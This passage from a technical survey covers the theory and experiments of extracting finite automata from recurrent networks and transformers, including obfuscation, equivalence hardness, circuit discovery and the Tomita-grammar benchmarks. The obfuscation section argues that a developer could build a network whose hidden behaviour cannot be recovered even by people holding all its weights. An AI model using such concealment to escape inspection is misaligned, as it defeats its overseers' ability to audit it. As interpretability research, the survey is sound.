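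The construction relies on a very strong assumption, that there is a permutation no polynomial-size circuit can reverse on more than polynomially many inputs. Wee showed that a similar assumption is unavoidable. No such checker could exist if some algorithm were noticeably faster than exhaustive search at finding an input that a given circuit accepts.

The restriction to yes-or-no questions also matters because the code always gives its owner a working copy of the checker, which queries do not. Wee proved that even this copy can be hidden only for classes of programs that can be learned exactly and efficiently from membership queries, and password checkers can't be learned this way. This is again the difference between prediction and translation, since the owner of a hashed password can label any string but can't write down the automaton.

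Indistinguishability obfuscation is a weaker goal than a virtual black box. It requires that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two circuits that have the same size and compute the same function. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) shows how to achieve this for all polynomial-size circuits, using four assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other purposes.

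This is enough to hide a password even if the original circuit stored it openly. A circuit that contains $w$ itself and one that contains only $F(w)$ can be padded to the same size. They compute the same function, so nobody can efficiently distinguish their obfuscated versions. An efficient extractor that recovered $w$ from the first obfuscated circuit would also have to recover it from the second, because otherwise its success or failure would tell the two apart. It would then have reversed $F$. A developer could therefore, in principle, build a network that hides some of its behaviour from people who have all its weights.

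### Code that generates labelled examples

In the survey *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) use the term "white-box learning" for a learner that has a different kind of code. Their learner receives a program that generates labelled examples, called a sampler. The sampler turns a string of random bits $r$ into an example and its label:

$$x = S_0(r), \qquad b = S_1(r)$$

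From this code, the learner must produce a hypothesis that predicts the labels of new examples almost as accurately as possible.

The eavesdropper in Kearns and Valiant's proof is in this position. Here $r$ is a message, $S_0$ encrypts it, and $S_1$ returns its last binary digit. She has all the code but still can't label an encrypted message she didn't create.

If she could reverse $S_0$, learning would be easy. She would find random bits that could have produced an example $x$, then apply $S_1$ to them to get a label. When the same example can have different labels, she would repeat this many times and take the majority. Goldberg and colleagues show that a learner can do this for every sampler exactly when auxiliary-input one-way functions do not exist. These are families of publicly described functions in which every efficient algorithm fails to reverse some members. This requirement is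 weaker than ordinary one-wayness because nobody needs to know how to find the hard members.

The proof in the other direction uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random. If auxiliary-input one-way functions exist, then so do pseudorandom generators with the same kind of public description. A sampler can run the generator, cut its output at a random point, and give the part before the cut as the example and the next bit as the label. A learner that predicts this bit better than chance can distinguish the generator's output from random bits, which breaks the generator.

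The equivalence holds when the learner has to do nearly as well as the best of all Boolean functions. If it only has to match the best circuit of some fixed size, learning is still easy when auxiliary-input one-way functions don't exist. Whether easy learning would rule those functions out is an open problem.

A sampler is much less useful than a network that labels inputs. Someone with the network can easily build a sampler by drawing random strings and running the network on them, but turning a sampler into a program that labels given strings may require reversing a one-way function. The theorem therefore applies to someone who has the program that generated a network's training data but not the network itself. It does not show that PAC-distillation is hard, because there the learner has the labelling network.

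### Deciding whether a network equals an automaton

The owner of a network can use L* to extract an automaton, but needs answers to equivalence queries to make the automaton exact. If the owner could compute those answers efficiently from the weights, L* would be an efficient exact extractor for every network with a small DFA, and could be used to invert $F$. For a hashed password, the first equivalence query is already as hard as the whole problem, because the only counterexample to the automaton that rejects everything is $w$.

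Other proofs show that checking whether an automaton matches a network can be hard even without cryptography. In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) mostly study networks that give each string a weight, as language models do, and compare them with probabilistic automata. They prove that no algorithm can always decide whether such a network and a probabilistic automaton are equivalent if the network uses ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and can store numbers with unlimited precision.

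The proof builds on work by Hava Siegelmann, who showed that such networks can simulate any computer program. A single unit can hold a stack of bits as the digits of a fraction, and two stacks are enough to simulate a Turing machine. Marzouk and de la Higuera use a one-state automaton that at each step either emits the letter a or stops, each with probability one half. Their network simulates a program and gives the same probabilities as the automaton until the program halts, then different ones. The network and the automaton are therefore equivalent exactly when the program never halts, which no algorithm can decide for every program.

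Limiting the length of the strings makes the problem decidable but still EXP-hard, so the worst cases take exponential time. That time is exponential only in the number of digits needed to write down the maximum length. The alphabet in the proof has only one letter, so for a maximum length of 1,000 there are just 1,001 strings to check.

If a network defines a valid probability distribution over strings, an algorithm can determine whether any string's probability differs by more than $c$ between the network and the automaton. It compares strings one by one until those checked have a total probability of at least $1-c$ in both. No remaining string can then have a probability above $c$ in either, so none can differ by more than $c$. This may take an enormous number of strings, and earlier work showed that no algorithm can decide, for ReLU networks in general, whether a network defines a valid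 distribution.

Marzouk and de la Higuera also proved that this comparison is NP-hard for strings of limited length, even if the network stores each number in only two bits. But the network in their proof has two hidden units and ignores its input. The difficulty comes entirely from the automaton, which encodes a logical formula. For each of the formula's clauses, the automaton branches at random into two paths, one for assignments that satisfy the clause and one for assignments that don't. We can therefore learn little from the proof about comparing a network with a DFA, whose transitions are never random.

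For DFAs, one can encode the formula in the network instead. Suppose a network reads $n$ bits as truth values for $n$ variables and accepts exactly when they satisfy every clause. The formula is unsatisfiable if and only if this network is equivalent to the DFA that rejects every string, so an algorithm that decides whether a network and a DFA are equivalent would also solve the satisfiability problem. The weights can be small whole numbers, so limiting the network to low precision doesn't make the equivalence problem easy.

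The table summarises the results by network type and precision. The last two rows follow from standard arguments about logical formulas and computations with limited memory.

| Network | Precision | Compared with | Strings | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU language model | unlimited | probabilistic automaton | all | undecidable |
| ReLU language model | unlimited | probabilistic automaton | up to a given length | EXP-hard |
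| ReLU language model with an acceptance threshold | unlimited | the DFA that rejects everything | all | undecidable |
| language model with valid probabilities | any | probabilistic automaton, within a tolerance | all | decidable |
| language model with valid probabilities | as low as two bits | probabilistic automaton, within a tolerance | up to a given length | NP-hard |
| network that accepts or rejects | low | the DFA that rejects everything | one fixed length | as hard as satisfiability |
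| network that accepts or rejects | fixed | any DFA | all | decidable, PSPACE-complete |

No algorithm can decide whether a ReLU network with unlimited precision and an acceptance threshold equals a given DFA. Marzouk and de la Higuera list the question as open for networks with an acceptance threshold, but their own results settle it in this case. They show that no algorithm can decide whether such a network accepts at least one string, and a network that accepts none equals the DFA that rejects everything.

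Real networks have fixed precision, so the question is decidable for them. But it is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as NP-complete problems, so no efficient method is likely to work for every network.

### A small network with a very large automaton

The hashed password has a small automaton that is hard to find. Some networks have the opposite problem, with an automaton that is easy to describe but too large to write down. Take a network that reads strings of a single letter and counts their length modulo 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Each counter is a ring of units, of which exactly one is active, and every letter moves the activity one step around the ring. The network accepts if all six counters are at zero. It needs

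$$2 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 11 + 13 = 41$$

units for the counters.

The smallest DFA for this language needs

$$2 \times 3 \times 5 \times 7 \times 11 \times 13 = 30{,}030$$

states. The network accepts a string exactly when its length is a multiple of 30,030. Two prefixes whose lengths leave different remainders need different numbers of further letters to reach the next multiple, so some continuation always tells them apart. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, each of the 30,030 remainders then needs its own state.

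A computer can handle 30,030 states, but the gap between the size of the network and the size of the DFA grows quickly. With the first ten primes, the network has 129 counter units and the DFA has about 6.5 billion states. This limit doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, because any extractor would have to write out all the states. Approximation avoids the problem here, since the automaton that rejects everything is wrong on only one length in 30,030. That wouldn't work for a rule that accepts about half of all lengths.

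A set of six small automata seems a better output for this network. It has 41 states in total, describes the network's behaviour exactly, and shows that the network does six separate jobs. Reading hidden states makes the set easy to find, because one run on a string of 13 letters takes every ring through a complete cycle and so reveals all the transitions. A breadth-first search that treated the whole hidden vector as a single state would need 30,031 queries. A learner that saw only accept or reject would see every non-empty string rejected until it tried one of length 30,030.

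Sets of automata also have disadvantages. A regular language has only one smallest DFA, apart from the names of the states, but there are often several ways to split that DFA into smaller automata. For example, a counter modulo 2 and a counter modulo 3 can together replace a counter modulo 6. Two researchers could therefore extract different sets from the same network and both describe its behaviour correctly, though perhaps only one set would match its internal organisation.

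Verification also becomes harder. Checking whether two DFAs accept the same strings takes polynomial time. But Dexter Kozen proved in 1977 that for a long list of DFAs, even deciding whether they all accept some common string is PSPACE-complete. So although a set of small automata is easier for a person to read, a computer can more easily check a single DFA, if it isn't too large.

### Finding the relevant part of a network

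To extract the six counters separately, the learner has to know which units belong to which ring. The rings are obvious in a hand-built network, but in a trained one a researcher would have to search for what interpretability researchers call circuits, groups of neurons that do a particular job.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard this search is in multi-layer perceptrons, which are plain layered networks. They count a set of neurons as sufficient if removing all the others leaves the network's output unchanged. The researcher has all the weights, so the only difficulty is computational. The table gives some of their results for circuits that must work on one given input (or, for patching, a given set of inputs) and for circuits that must work on every possible input.

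| The researcher wants | For given inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| a sufficient circuit of at most a given size | NP-complete | $\Sigma^p_2$-complete |
| a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| a small set of neurons to patch so that the output changes to a chosen one | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| a sufficient circuit with one neuron known to be essential | polynomial time | open |

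The class $\Sigma^p_2$ contains problems of the form "is there a circuit that works for every input?" Such problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones, because even checking a proposed circuit can require a search through all inputs. Satisfiability solvers often work well in practice on NP-complete problems, but Adolfi and colleagues point out that this option isn't available for finding small sufficient circuits that work on all inputs.

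The searches in the top three rows remain intractable even when the network has few layers and several of its other features are small. Adolfi and colleagues also show that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest possible size, under any of the five notions of approximation they considered.

The easy case in the bottom row requires much less. One can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. The remaining neurons are sufficient, and the restored one is essential, but the circuit may contain many others that contribute nothing. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular automated methods, which also remove components one by one, succeed at this easier task and not at finding the smallest circuit. They think this partly explains why circuits that look accurate on test data often fail on other inputs.

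These results are only indirectly relevant to automata, because an extractor doesn't need the smallest group of neurons. Suppose 10 of a parity network's 50 activations determine its state. There are about 10 billion ways to choose 10 activations out of 50, but a researcher who chose 15 that included those 10 could still recover both states. The extra five would matter only if they made one state look like many. The hardness results still imply that no efficient procedure can find the smallest relevant group in every network.

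### Constructed and trained networks

One objection to all these proofs is that they use networks designed to be difficult. The hashed password, for example, was built into its network rather than learned in training. The undecidability proof also needs unlimited precision, while real networks store their numbers with a fixed number of bits.

For the hashed password, the reply is fairly convincing. If the training strings are random, they will almost never include a long password, so the network won't learn to accept it from them. If the training data does include the password, anyone who has the data can find it. It is also not obvious why ordinary training would produce a one-way permutation when storing the password directly would be simpler. None of this proves that a trained network can't store a rare string in a form that is hard to read, and someone who has only the weights can't check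 the training data.

The size problem is more likely to arise in trained networks, because a network can easily track several things at once without being designed to make extraction hard. If it tracks 20 independent yes-or-no facts about a text, and all of them can affect its later output, the smallest equivalent DFA has at least $2^{20}$ states, or about a million.

There seems to be no general proof that training makes exact extraction easy or hard. The closest result may be one Boix-Adserà cites about gradient training on functions of a few bits, but it concerns how easily one can read certain features, not how to extract an automaton. Goldberg and colleagues make the related point that machine learning's practical success doesn't contradict the fact that learning arbitrary circuits would break standard cryptography, because practical methods are not known to work for all circuits.

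Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have internal structure that makes circuits easier to find, such as several circuits that do the same job. They think the evidence so far is against this, because existing methods often give inconsistent results or find circuits that don't reproduce the network's behaviour. But these failures are weak evidence about the networks, since a better method might succeed on the same ones.

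A more specific, long-standing hypothesis about recurrent networks is that a network trained well on a regular language groups its hidden vectors into clusters, each corresponding to a state of the smallest DFA. Most early extraction methods relied on this hypothesis, and Marzouk examined it in experiments. If it holds and the clusters are far enough apart, reading hidden states gives the learner nearly the same information as label queries, and a breadth-first search can recover the automaton. The hashed-password network violates the hypothesis by giving every prefix of up to $n$ bits a separate hidden vector.

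## Experiments on recurrent networks with a known automaton

Researchers who know the correct automaton in advance can test whether a trained network keeps one cluster of hidden vectors for each of the automaton's states. They usually choose a regular language, train a recurrent network on labelled strings, extract an automaton from the network, and compare that automaton with both the true DFA and the network.

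Comparing an extracted automaton with the true DFA and comparing it with the network can give different results. If the network has learned the language imperfectly, an extractor that returns the true DFA has described the network incorrectly, but a researcher who checks only against the true DFA would count this as a success.

Most experiments use the seven Tomita grammars, a set of small regular languages from 1982. The sizes below include the dead state, which some papers leave out.

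| Grammar | Strings in the language | States in the smallest DFA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s | 2 |
| 2 | 10 repeated any number of times | 3 |
| 3 | no odd-length run of 0s anywhere after an odd-length run of 1s | 5 |
| 4 | no 000 | 4 |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 |
| 6 | the number of 0s minus the number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, where any block may be empty | 5 |

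The main extraction methods date from the early 1990s to 2022, and researchers tested them on networks with at most a few hundred units per layer.

### Clustering hidden vectors

C. Lee Giles and colleagues introduced the oldest method in the early 1990s. A typical version works as follows:

1. Run the network on many strings and record the hidden vector after every symbol.
2. Divide the vectors into groups, and treat each group as a state.
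3. Make the group that contains the network's initial vector the starting state.
4. For each group and each symbol, add a transition to the group where most of the resulting vectors land.
5. Mark a group as accepting if the network accepts after most of its vectors, and then merge equivalent states.

Omlin and Giles (1996) formed the groups by dividing the range of each activation into equal intervals. With two intervals per activation, a network with eight activations has 256 possible groups, and one with 50 has more than $10^{15}$. When Weiss and colleagues tried this on their own networks, they could not extract a complete DFA in 1,000 seconds. The partial automata often had over 60,000 states and could process almost no strings of 1,000 symbols.

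A common alternative is k-means, which groups vectors around a chosen number of centres. Merrill and Tsilivis used it with 20 centres as a baseline and recovered the correct DFA for grammars 1 to 6. For grammar 7 it produced a single state and 57% accuracy, little better than chance. Weiss and colleagues tried up to 100 centres on networks trained to recognise balanced parentheses, and the best automata were only roughly right up to a nesting depth of three. Both methods fix the groups before extraction begins, so extraction cannot correct a bad choice.

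### Whether the partition creates the automaton

A more basic objection is that grouping hidden vectors may produce an automaton that the network doesn't implement. Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold*, in the early 1990s, that this can happen for two reasons. The network may be sensitive to initial conditions, so that tiny differences between hidden vectors grow over time. Measuring a continuous system in discrete categories can also make it look like a finite-state machine, whatever it is doing.

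Both problems appear in a network with one activation $h$ between 0 and 1 that, at every symbol, doubles $h$ and drops the whole-number part. Two values that differ by a millionth will be in different halves of the range within about 20 symbols. If an extractor treats each half as a state, no single transition from either state is correct, because some values in each half move to the lower half and others to the upper. An extractor that follows one sample from each half, or takes a majority vote, will still produce a tidy two-state automaton. If it used ten intervals instead of two, it would produce a different automaton from the same network.

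Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved a theorem that partly answers this question. It applies to recurrent networks that carry out a finite-state computation robustly, staying correct on every string even if a little noise disturbs the hidden vector at each step. The hidden vectors of such a network must be organised to match the states of the smallest DFA for that computation.

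The main reason is that hidden vectors for different states must be at least $2\rho$ apart, where $\rho$ is the farthest the noise can move a vector. If two prefixes led to different states but their vectors were closer than that, the noise could move both vectors to the point halfway between them. The network would then treat the two prefixes alike, although some continuation requires different outputs.

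Kolen's objection doesn't contradict Casey's theorem, because the doubling network isn't robust. For a robust network, the theorem guarantees that a correct grouping of the vectors exists, but researchers still have to find it. One state may also occupy several separate regions, which would look like several states. Researchers can't tell from the extracted automaton alone whether the network is robust, because a bad grouping also yields an automaton.

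### Using hidden states to look for counterexamples

Weiss and colleagues found a way to use a partition without trusting it. They run L*, with the network answering its membership queries, and use the hidden vectors only to search for counterexamples:

1. Put all hidden vectors in one group, and let L* propose an automaton.
2. Feed the same prefixes to the network and the automaton, and record which automaton state goes with each group of vectors.
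3. If the network and the automaton disagree on a prefix, return it to L* as a counterexample.
4. If one group goes with two automaton states, take a prefix that led to each of them and a continuation that the automaton treats differently after the two. Run the network on both prefixes followed by this continuation.
5. If the network disagrees with the automaton on either string, return that string as a counterexample. Otherwise the group has combined two prefixes that the network treats differently, so train a classifier to split it, and go back to step 2.
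6. Stop when there are no conflicts left or time runs out.

The first split cuts the space along about ten activations at once, because the procedure might otherwise accept a very small, wrong automaton.

The algorithm checks every counterexample against the network before using it, so each state in the final automaton reflects a real difference in the network's behaviour. This removes half of Kolen's problem, since a bad partition can't add false states. It can still hide real ones, because the search ends early if the groups are too coarse but happen to agree with the automaton.

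The method recovered the correct DFA from networks trained on each of the seven Tomita grammars in under two seconds. Weiss and colleagues also trained 54 networks on randomly generated DFAs, and the method recovered exactly the target language from 36 of them. In one case it stopped at a two-state automaton that described the network poorly.

They also compared the method with L* using random strings in place of equivalence queries. The networks had learned balanced parentheses among the 26 letters of the alphabet. Both searches had 400 seconds and the same two starting examples. The hidden-state search produced automata that were correct up to a nesting depth of eight and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings. The automata found with random strings were correct only up to depths of two and three, and agreed with the networks on 87% and 94% of the training strings.

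The result fits the prediction from the theory of label queries that hidden states save the most work when only long continuations distinguish states. After eight opening brackets, the shortest continuation that completes the string is eight closing brackets. A random string of eight symbols from this alphabet has about a one in 380 billion chance of matching it. But random strings are a weak form of black-box testing, so the experiment doesn't show that better-chosen strings would also have failed.

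Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud use a similar combination of L* and a partition, but divide the hidden space with hyperplanes, which are flat boundaries.

### Merging the states of a prefix tree

Merrill and Tsilivis wanted a method that works from a fixed set of strings and needs no equivalence queries. Their algorithm starts with an automaton that has memorised the strings, and makes it smaller:

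1. Sample some strings, run the network on them, and record its output and hidden vector after every prefix.
2. Build a prefix tree, an automaton with a separate state for every prefix.
3. Merge two states if the network accepts after both or rejects after both, and if the cosine similarity of their hidden vectors is above a threshold, usually 0.99.
4. Minimise the resulting automaton.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. The threshold of 0.99 makes sense if training has pushed the activations close to their limits of −1 and 1. In a network with 100 activations, two different vectors at these limits have opposite signs in at least one position, so their similarity is at most

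$$\frac{99 - 1}{100} = 0.98$$

The threshold then never merges two different vectors. Merrill and Tsilivis proved a version of this that holds even when activations fall slightly short of the limits.

With 300 strings of ten symbols, the algorithm found the correct DFA for grammars 1 to 6 in all five runs. For grammar 7, it succeeded in three of five runs, with an average accuracy of 99.6%. The results depended heavily on the threshold. For grammar 2, a threshold of 0.5 merged too many states and gave an automaton that accepted only the empty string. A strict threshold left many redundant states, which the final minimisation removed.

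More training can also make extraction easier without improving measured accuracy. A network trained on grammar 6 was fully accurate on test strings after both 2 and 20 rounds of training, but the algorithm needed far fewer strings to extract the correct automaton after 20 rounds.

Merrill and Tsilivis compared their results with k-means and with the unmerged prefix tree. The tree is an easy baseline to beat because it never accepts a string it hasn't stored. An older algorithm that merges states using only the labels would have been a more informative baseline. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much the hidden vectors contributed beyond what 300 labelled strings provide for languages this small.

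### Hidden states against better black-box tests

The most direct test of hidden states against black-box methods dates from 2022. Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, describes it in detail. It compares three versions of L*, which differ only in how they look for counterexamples:

- The hidden-state version is the method of Weiss and colleagues, run with their own code.
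- The random version tests random strings, with sample sizes from Angluin's formula.
- The model-guided version uses the automaton that L* has learned so far. A typical test goes to a known state, takes a random walk from there, and ends with a continuation that distinguishes known states.

Only the first version reads activations. The networks had two hidden layers of 50 units and were fully accurate on their training and validation data. Each extraction had a time limit of 500 seconds. The table gives the size of each final automaton, with the number of counterexamples in brackets.

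| Grammar | Hidden states | Random strings | Model-guided tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (1) | 25 (4) | 46 (11) |
| 2 | 3 (2) | 8 (3) | 44 (11) |
| 3 | 5 (3) | 5 (3) | 3,945 (85) |
| 4 | 4 (1) | 4 (1) | 4 (1) |
| 5 | 5 (3) | 32 (6) | 4,953 (115) |
| 6 | 11,975 (67) | 318 (6) | 15,084 (121) |
| 7 | 2 (1) | 5 (1) | 33 (7) |

L* adds a state only when the network's outputs require it, so a larger automaton captures more of the network's behaviour. By this measure, model-guided testing came out ahead on six grammars and tied on grammar 4. Even random strings did better than hidden states on four grammars and worse only on grammar 6.

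For grammars 1 to 4, the hidden-state version returned an automaton of the same size as the true DFA. But for three of these grammars, the network didn't follow the true DFA, and model-guided testing found strings that the network misclassified. By the standard of the older experiments, all four extractions would still be complete successes. For grammar 7, the hidden-state version stopped at two states, fewer than the true DFA has.

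Muškardin also counted the tests needed to find each counterexample for a network trained on grammar 3. Both black-box versions reached the true five-state DFA after two counterexamples and at most 13 tests. The table shows the results after that point.

| Hypothesis | Tests until random strings refuted it | Tests until model-guided testing refuted it |
|---|---|---|
| the true DFA, 5 states | 33,929 | 1,428 |
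| the next one | 20,143 | 11 |
| the one after that | 30,111 | 124 |

Random testing then stopped at 46 states. Model-guided testing reached 431 states in the rounds that Muškardin lists, and never again needed more than 13 tests to find a counterexample. The first mistake is hard to find because the true DFA does not show where the network departs from it. Once L* has added states for that mistake, further tests can start from those states.

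Hidden states had done very well on balanced parentheses in 2018, but this time the hidden-state version stopped after finding two counterexamples. Model-guided testing refuted its final automaton within about five seconds, and a variant that concentrates on symbols that change the state, here the brackets, did so in a few hundredths of a second. Random testing also stopped after two counterexamples, and model-guided testing refuted the resulting automaton after 166 tests on average.

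These experiments show that good tests can find more of a network's mistakes than this particular use of hidden states, but not that hidden states are useless. The hidden-state version stops as soon as its partition agrees with the automaton, when it could continue with model-guided tests. The versions also had the same time limit rather than the same number of queries, and each row of the main table is one representative run, not an average.

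The larger automata aren't always more useful either. Random testing took nearly 34,000 strings to find one that the network for grammar 3 classified differently from the true DFA, so the five-state automaton is an excellent approximation for strings like those. It is also far easier to read than one with 3,945 states. But for someone looking for unexpected behaviour, the strings on which the network and the DFA differ matter most.

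The black-box method also won TAYSIR, a 2023 competition in which participants received trained recurrent networks and transformers and had to produce simple models of them. Seven teams submitted solutions. Muškardin reports that five of the eleven networks in the yes-or-no track behaved like DFAs with between two and nine states. Participants could have used the activations, so the win is some evidence that a good extractor doesn't need them. But the judges also scored speed and memory use, and the competition didn't compare versions of one method with and without activations.

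### Whether clusters match the true states

The results above could mean that hidden vectors carry little information about the automaton's states, or that the extractor used them badly. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, examined the vectors directly. They trained 1,416 recurrent networks of four types on 59 regular languages, most of them randomly generated, and kept the 1,350 networks that were at least 80% accurate.

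For each network, they ran 2,000 strings through the network and the true automaton side by side. This gave about 10,000 hidden vectors, each labelled with the true state. They then clustered the vectors without the labels and measured how far each cluster mixed different states. If a cluster has $n_k$ vectors, of which $n_{q,k}$ belong to state $q$, its ambiguity is

$$-\sum_{q} \frac{n_{q,k}}{n_k} \log_{|Q|} \frac{n_{q,k}}{n_k}$$

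where $|Q|$ is the number of states. The ambiguity is 0 if all the vectors belong to one state and 1 if they are spread evenly over all the states. For parity, a cluster with 90 vectors from Even and 10 from Odd has an ambiguity of 0.47.

Logistic regression, which uses weighted sums of the activations, assigned every sampled vector to its true state in 91% of the networks. This gives some support to the idea that a theorem like Boix-Adserà's might hold for automata. However, correct classification requires only that the true state get the highest score, which is weaker than the exact match that such a theorem would probably assume.

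Logistic regression also needs the true states as training labels, which an extractor doesn't have. Results without labels were worse. K-means with eight clusters per true state separated the states perfectly in 58% of the networks. Its average ambiguity was 0.018, but the worst case was 0.67. Mean shift, another clustering method, was perfect for 1,331 of the 1,350 networks, but sometimes only by dividing about 2,500 vectors into as many as 1,500 clusters, which are too small to give much information about which vectors belong together.

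The networks also tended to have several clusters for one state, a mild form of unfolding. When the clusters were unambiguous, minimising the extracted automaton still gave the true one.

The clusters matched the states most clearly in gated recurrent units (GRUs) and least clearly in simple networks with ReLU units. Ambiguity fell as accuracy rose during training. Muškardin and colleagues also built networks that implemented an automaton by design, added noise to the weights and trained the networks again. K-means with eight clusters per state was perfect for 90 of the 95 such networks that became fully accurate. The 58% for ordinary networks is therefore partly due to how training starts.

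Together, the two studies suggest that extraction tends to fail at the step of assigning state labels to hidden vectors. In most networks, the vectors contain the information about the automaton's states, and someone who already knows the states can read it easily.

### How states merge during training

*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) offers an explanation of why a trained network would have clusters. It describes a network of 100 ReLU units that learned parity from all strings of up to ten symbols. The experimenters extracted an automaton after every round of training.

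At first the automaton had few states and random outputs. It then grew into a complete tree, in which every training string had its own path. A tree for all strings of up to ten symbols has 2,047 states, but an automaton for parity needs only two. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge, until the automaton was finite and the network became accurate on strings of any length. The researchers tested the network on strings of up to 10,000 symbols.

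The proposed cause is the continuity of the network's outputs. Suppose two prefixes have nearby hidden vectors and need the same outputs from then on, but the network is right about only one of them. Moving the other vector closer is then a quick way to reduce the error. A simplified mathematical model gives two conditions for a complete merger. The training data must never require different outputs after the same continuation, and

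$$C < N\,G^{\,n-m}$$

must hold. Here $m$ is the length of the shorter prefix, $n$ is the length of the shortest continuation in the data, $N$ is the number of continuations, $C$ is a constant that depends on the network, and $G$ is a number below 1 that is smaller when the initial weights are smaller. Longer prefixes therefore merge more easily, and so do prefixes with more continuations in the training data. Short prefixes may keep redundant states of their own.

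In the experiment, all 103,460 pairs of vectors that merged agreed on every possible future output. This is good evidence that training can undo unfolding, and it fits Merrill and Tsilivis's finding that extra training makes extraction easier. But a network can fit all its training data while its states still form a tree, so high training accuracy doesn't show that merging has happened. The condition on outputs also covers only continuations in the training data, so two prefixes that differ only on other strings could still merge under the model.

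### Numerical inputs and real languages

In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) adapted the algorithm of Merrill and Tsilivis to networks that read real numbers instead of symbols from a small alphabet. Transitions in their automata are labelled with intervals, so one transition might cover every number from 0 to 10. Each state stores a range for every activation, and the algorithm merges two states if the vectors formed by the midpoints of their ranges point in nearly the same direction.

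Slimi and colleagues tested the method on versions of the Tomita grammars in which negative and non-negative numbers replace the two letters. The extracted automata had between one and four states, not counting dead states, and agreed fully with the networks on the test sequences for all seven languages. However, the researcher has to divide the numbers into classes before extraction starts, and with the right division these languages are as simple as the originals. Slimi and colleagues did not compare the method with one that ignores hidden states.

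Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, used clustering to build transducers for real languages. A transducer is an automaton that also writes output as it reads, for example turning "run" and a grammatical tag into "runs". Their method aligns the input and output symbols of each training pair, then trains a simple recurrent network to predict each output symbol. It clusters the network's hidden vectors with k-means and splits any cluster in which the same input symbol leads to conflicting transitions.

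The baselines were OSTIA, a classical algorithm that merges the states of a prefix tree, and a variant called DD-OSTIA. The table gives the share of unseen words that each transducer inflected correctly in two of the languages, along with the results of hand-written transducers.

| Language | Written by hand | OSTIA | DD-OSTIA | From hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akan | 1.000 | 0.533 | 0.615 | 0.975 |
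| Swahili | 1.000 | 0.569 | 0.541 | 0.526 |

The hidden-state method beat both baselines in 21 of 22 languages, often by a wide margin, and lost only in Swahili. This is a strong practical result for someone who needs a fast transducer and has no expert to write one.

The comparison with OSTIA and DD-OSTIA is much weaker evidence about the value of hidden states, because these algorithms learn only from the original word pairs. The method of Ginn and colleagues has two further advantages, both of which a black-box learner could use. The network may have generalised better from the data than the baselines, and it labels additional artificial inputs, such as known words with new combinations of tags. If OSTIA received the same artificial inputs with the network's outputs, it might close much of the gap.

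### A fair test of hidden states

To isolate the value of hidden states, two learners would have to run the same network on the same strings, with the same limits on queries and computing time, and only one could receive the activations. They should use the same algorithm as far as possible. For example, both could run L* with model-guided tests, and one could use the activations to decide which tests to try first.

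The languages should include some in which only long continuations distinguish the states, because access to hidden states will probably save the most work there. The researcher should also compare both extracted automata with the network as well as with the true DFA, on ordinary strings and on strings chosen to expose disagreements.

None of the experiments above meets all these conditions. The 2018 test on balanced parentheses comes closest, because both searches used L* and had the same time limit and starting examples. But its black-box learner relied on random strings, and model-guided tests later proved much better at finding mistakes in networks trained on the same kind of language.

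## Experiments on transformers trained on known state machines

A transformer can use its activations at every earlier position, so it doesn't have to update a state after each symbol and can do most of the computation at the end of the sequence.

In a transformer, two prefixes with the same vector at their last symbol may still lead to different outputs on the same continuation, which cannot happen in a recurrent network. This weakens one of the best arguments for reading hidden states.

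### Reaching the final state without the intermediate ones

A transformer could imitate a recurrent network by making one transition per layer, but would then need 100 layers for a string of 100 symbols. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that far fewer are enough. They call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the string.

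The general shortcut treats each symbol as a function that maps every state to its next state. For parity, 1 is the function "switch" and 0 is "stay". On the string 1011, the first layer combines neighbouring symbols, so 10 becomes "switch" and 11 becomes "stay". The second layer combines these two into "switch", which takes the machine from Even to Odd. Each layer doubles the number of symbols combined into one function, so seven layers are enough for 100 symbols. This works for every automaton, and the width of the network grows only polynomially with the number of states.

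Many automata have even shallower shortcuts. One layer is enough for parity, because attention can add up the 1s in the whole string and the feedforward network can then compute whether the total is even. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can simulate any automaton built from counters and resettable memory cells, however long the string is. No fixed number of layers is enough to track the order of five objects under arbitrary rearrangements, unless a widely held conjecture about circuits is false.

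To find out whether training produces shortcuts, they trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using strings of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs was over 99% accurate on new strings of the same kind. But accuracy on parity fell when the share of 1s differed from the one half used in training, and it dropped sharply on longer strings. A recurrent network made no errors in either test. The transformers' failures fit the counting shortcut, since a feedforward network that never received a total of 90 in training was never trained to classify 90 as even.

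Shortcuts make states harder to read off activations. In the middle of a network that counts, an extractor would find up to 101 different totals for strings of up to 100 symbols, instead of the two states Even and Odd. This is a mild form of unfolding, which merging equivalent states would undo. In a network that uses the general shortcut, a middle-layer vector might encode the function from each starting state to the state reached after the last eight symbols, without showing which state the machine has actually reached. An automaton with five states has up to $5^5 = 3{,}125$ such functions.

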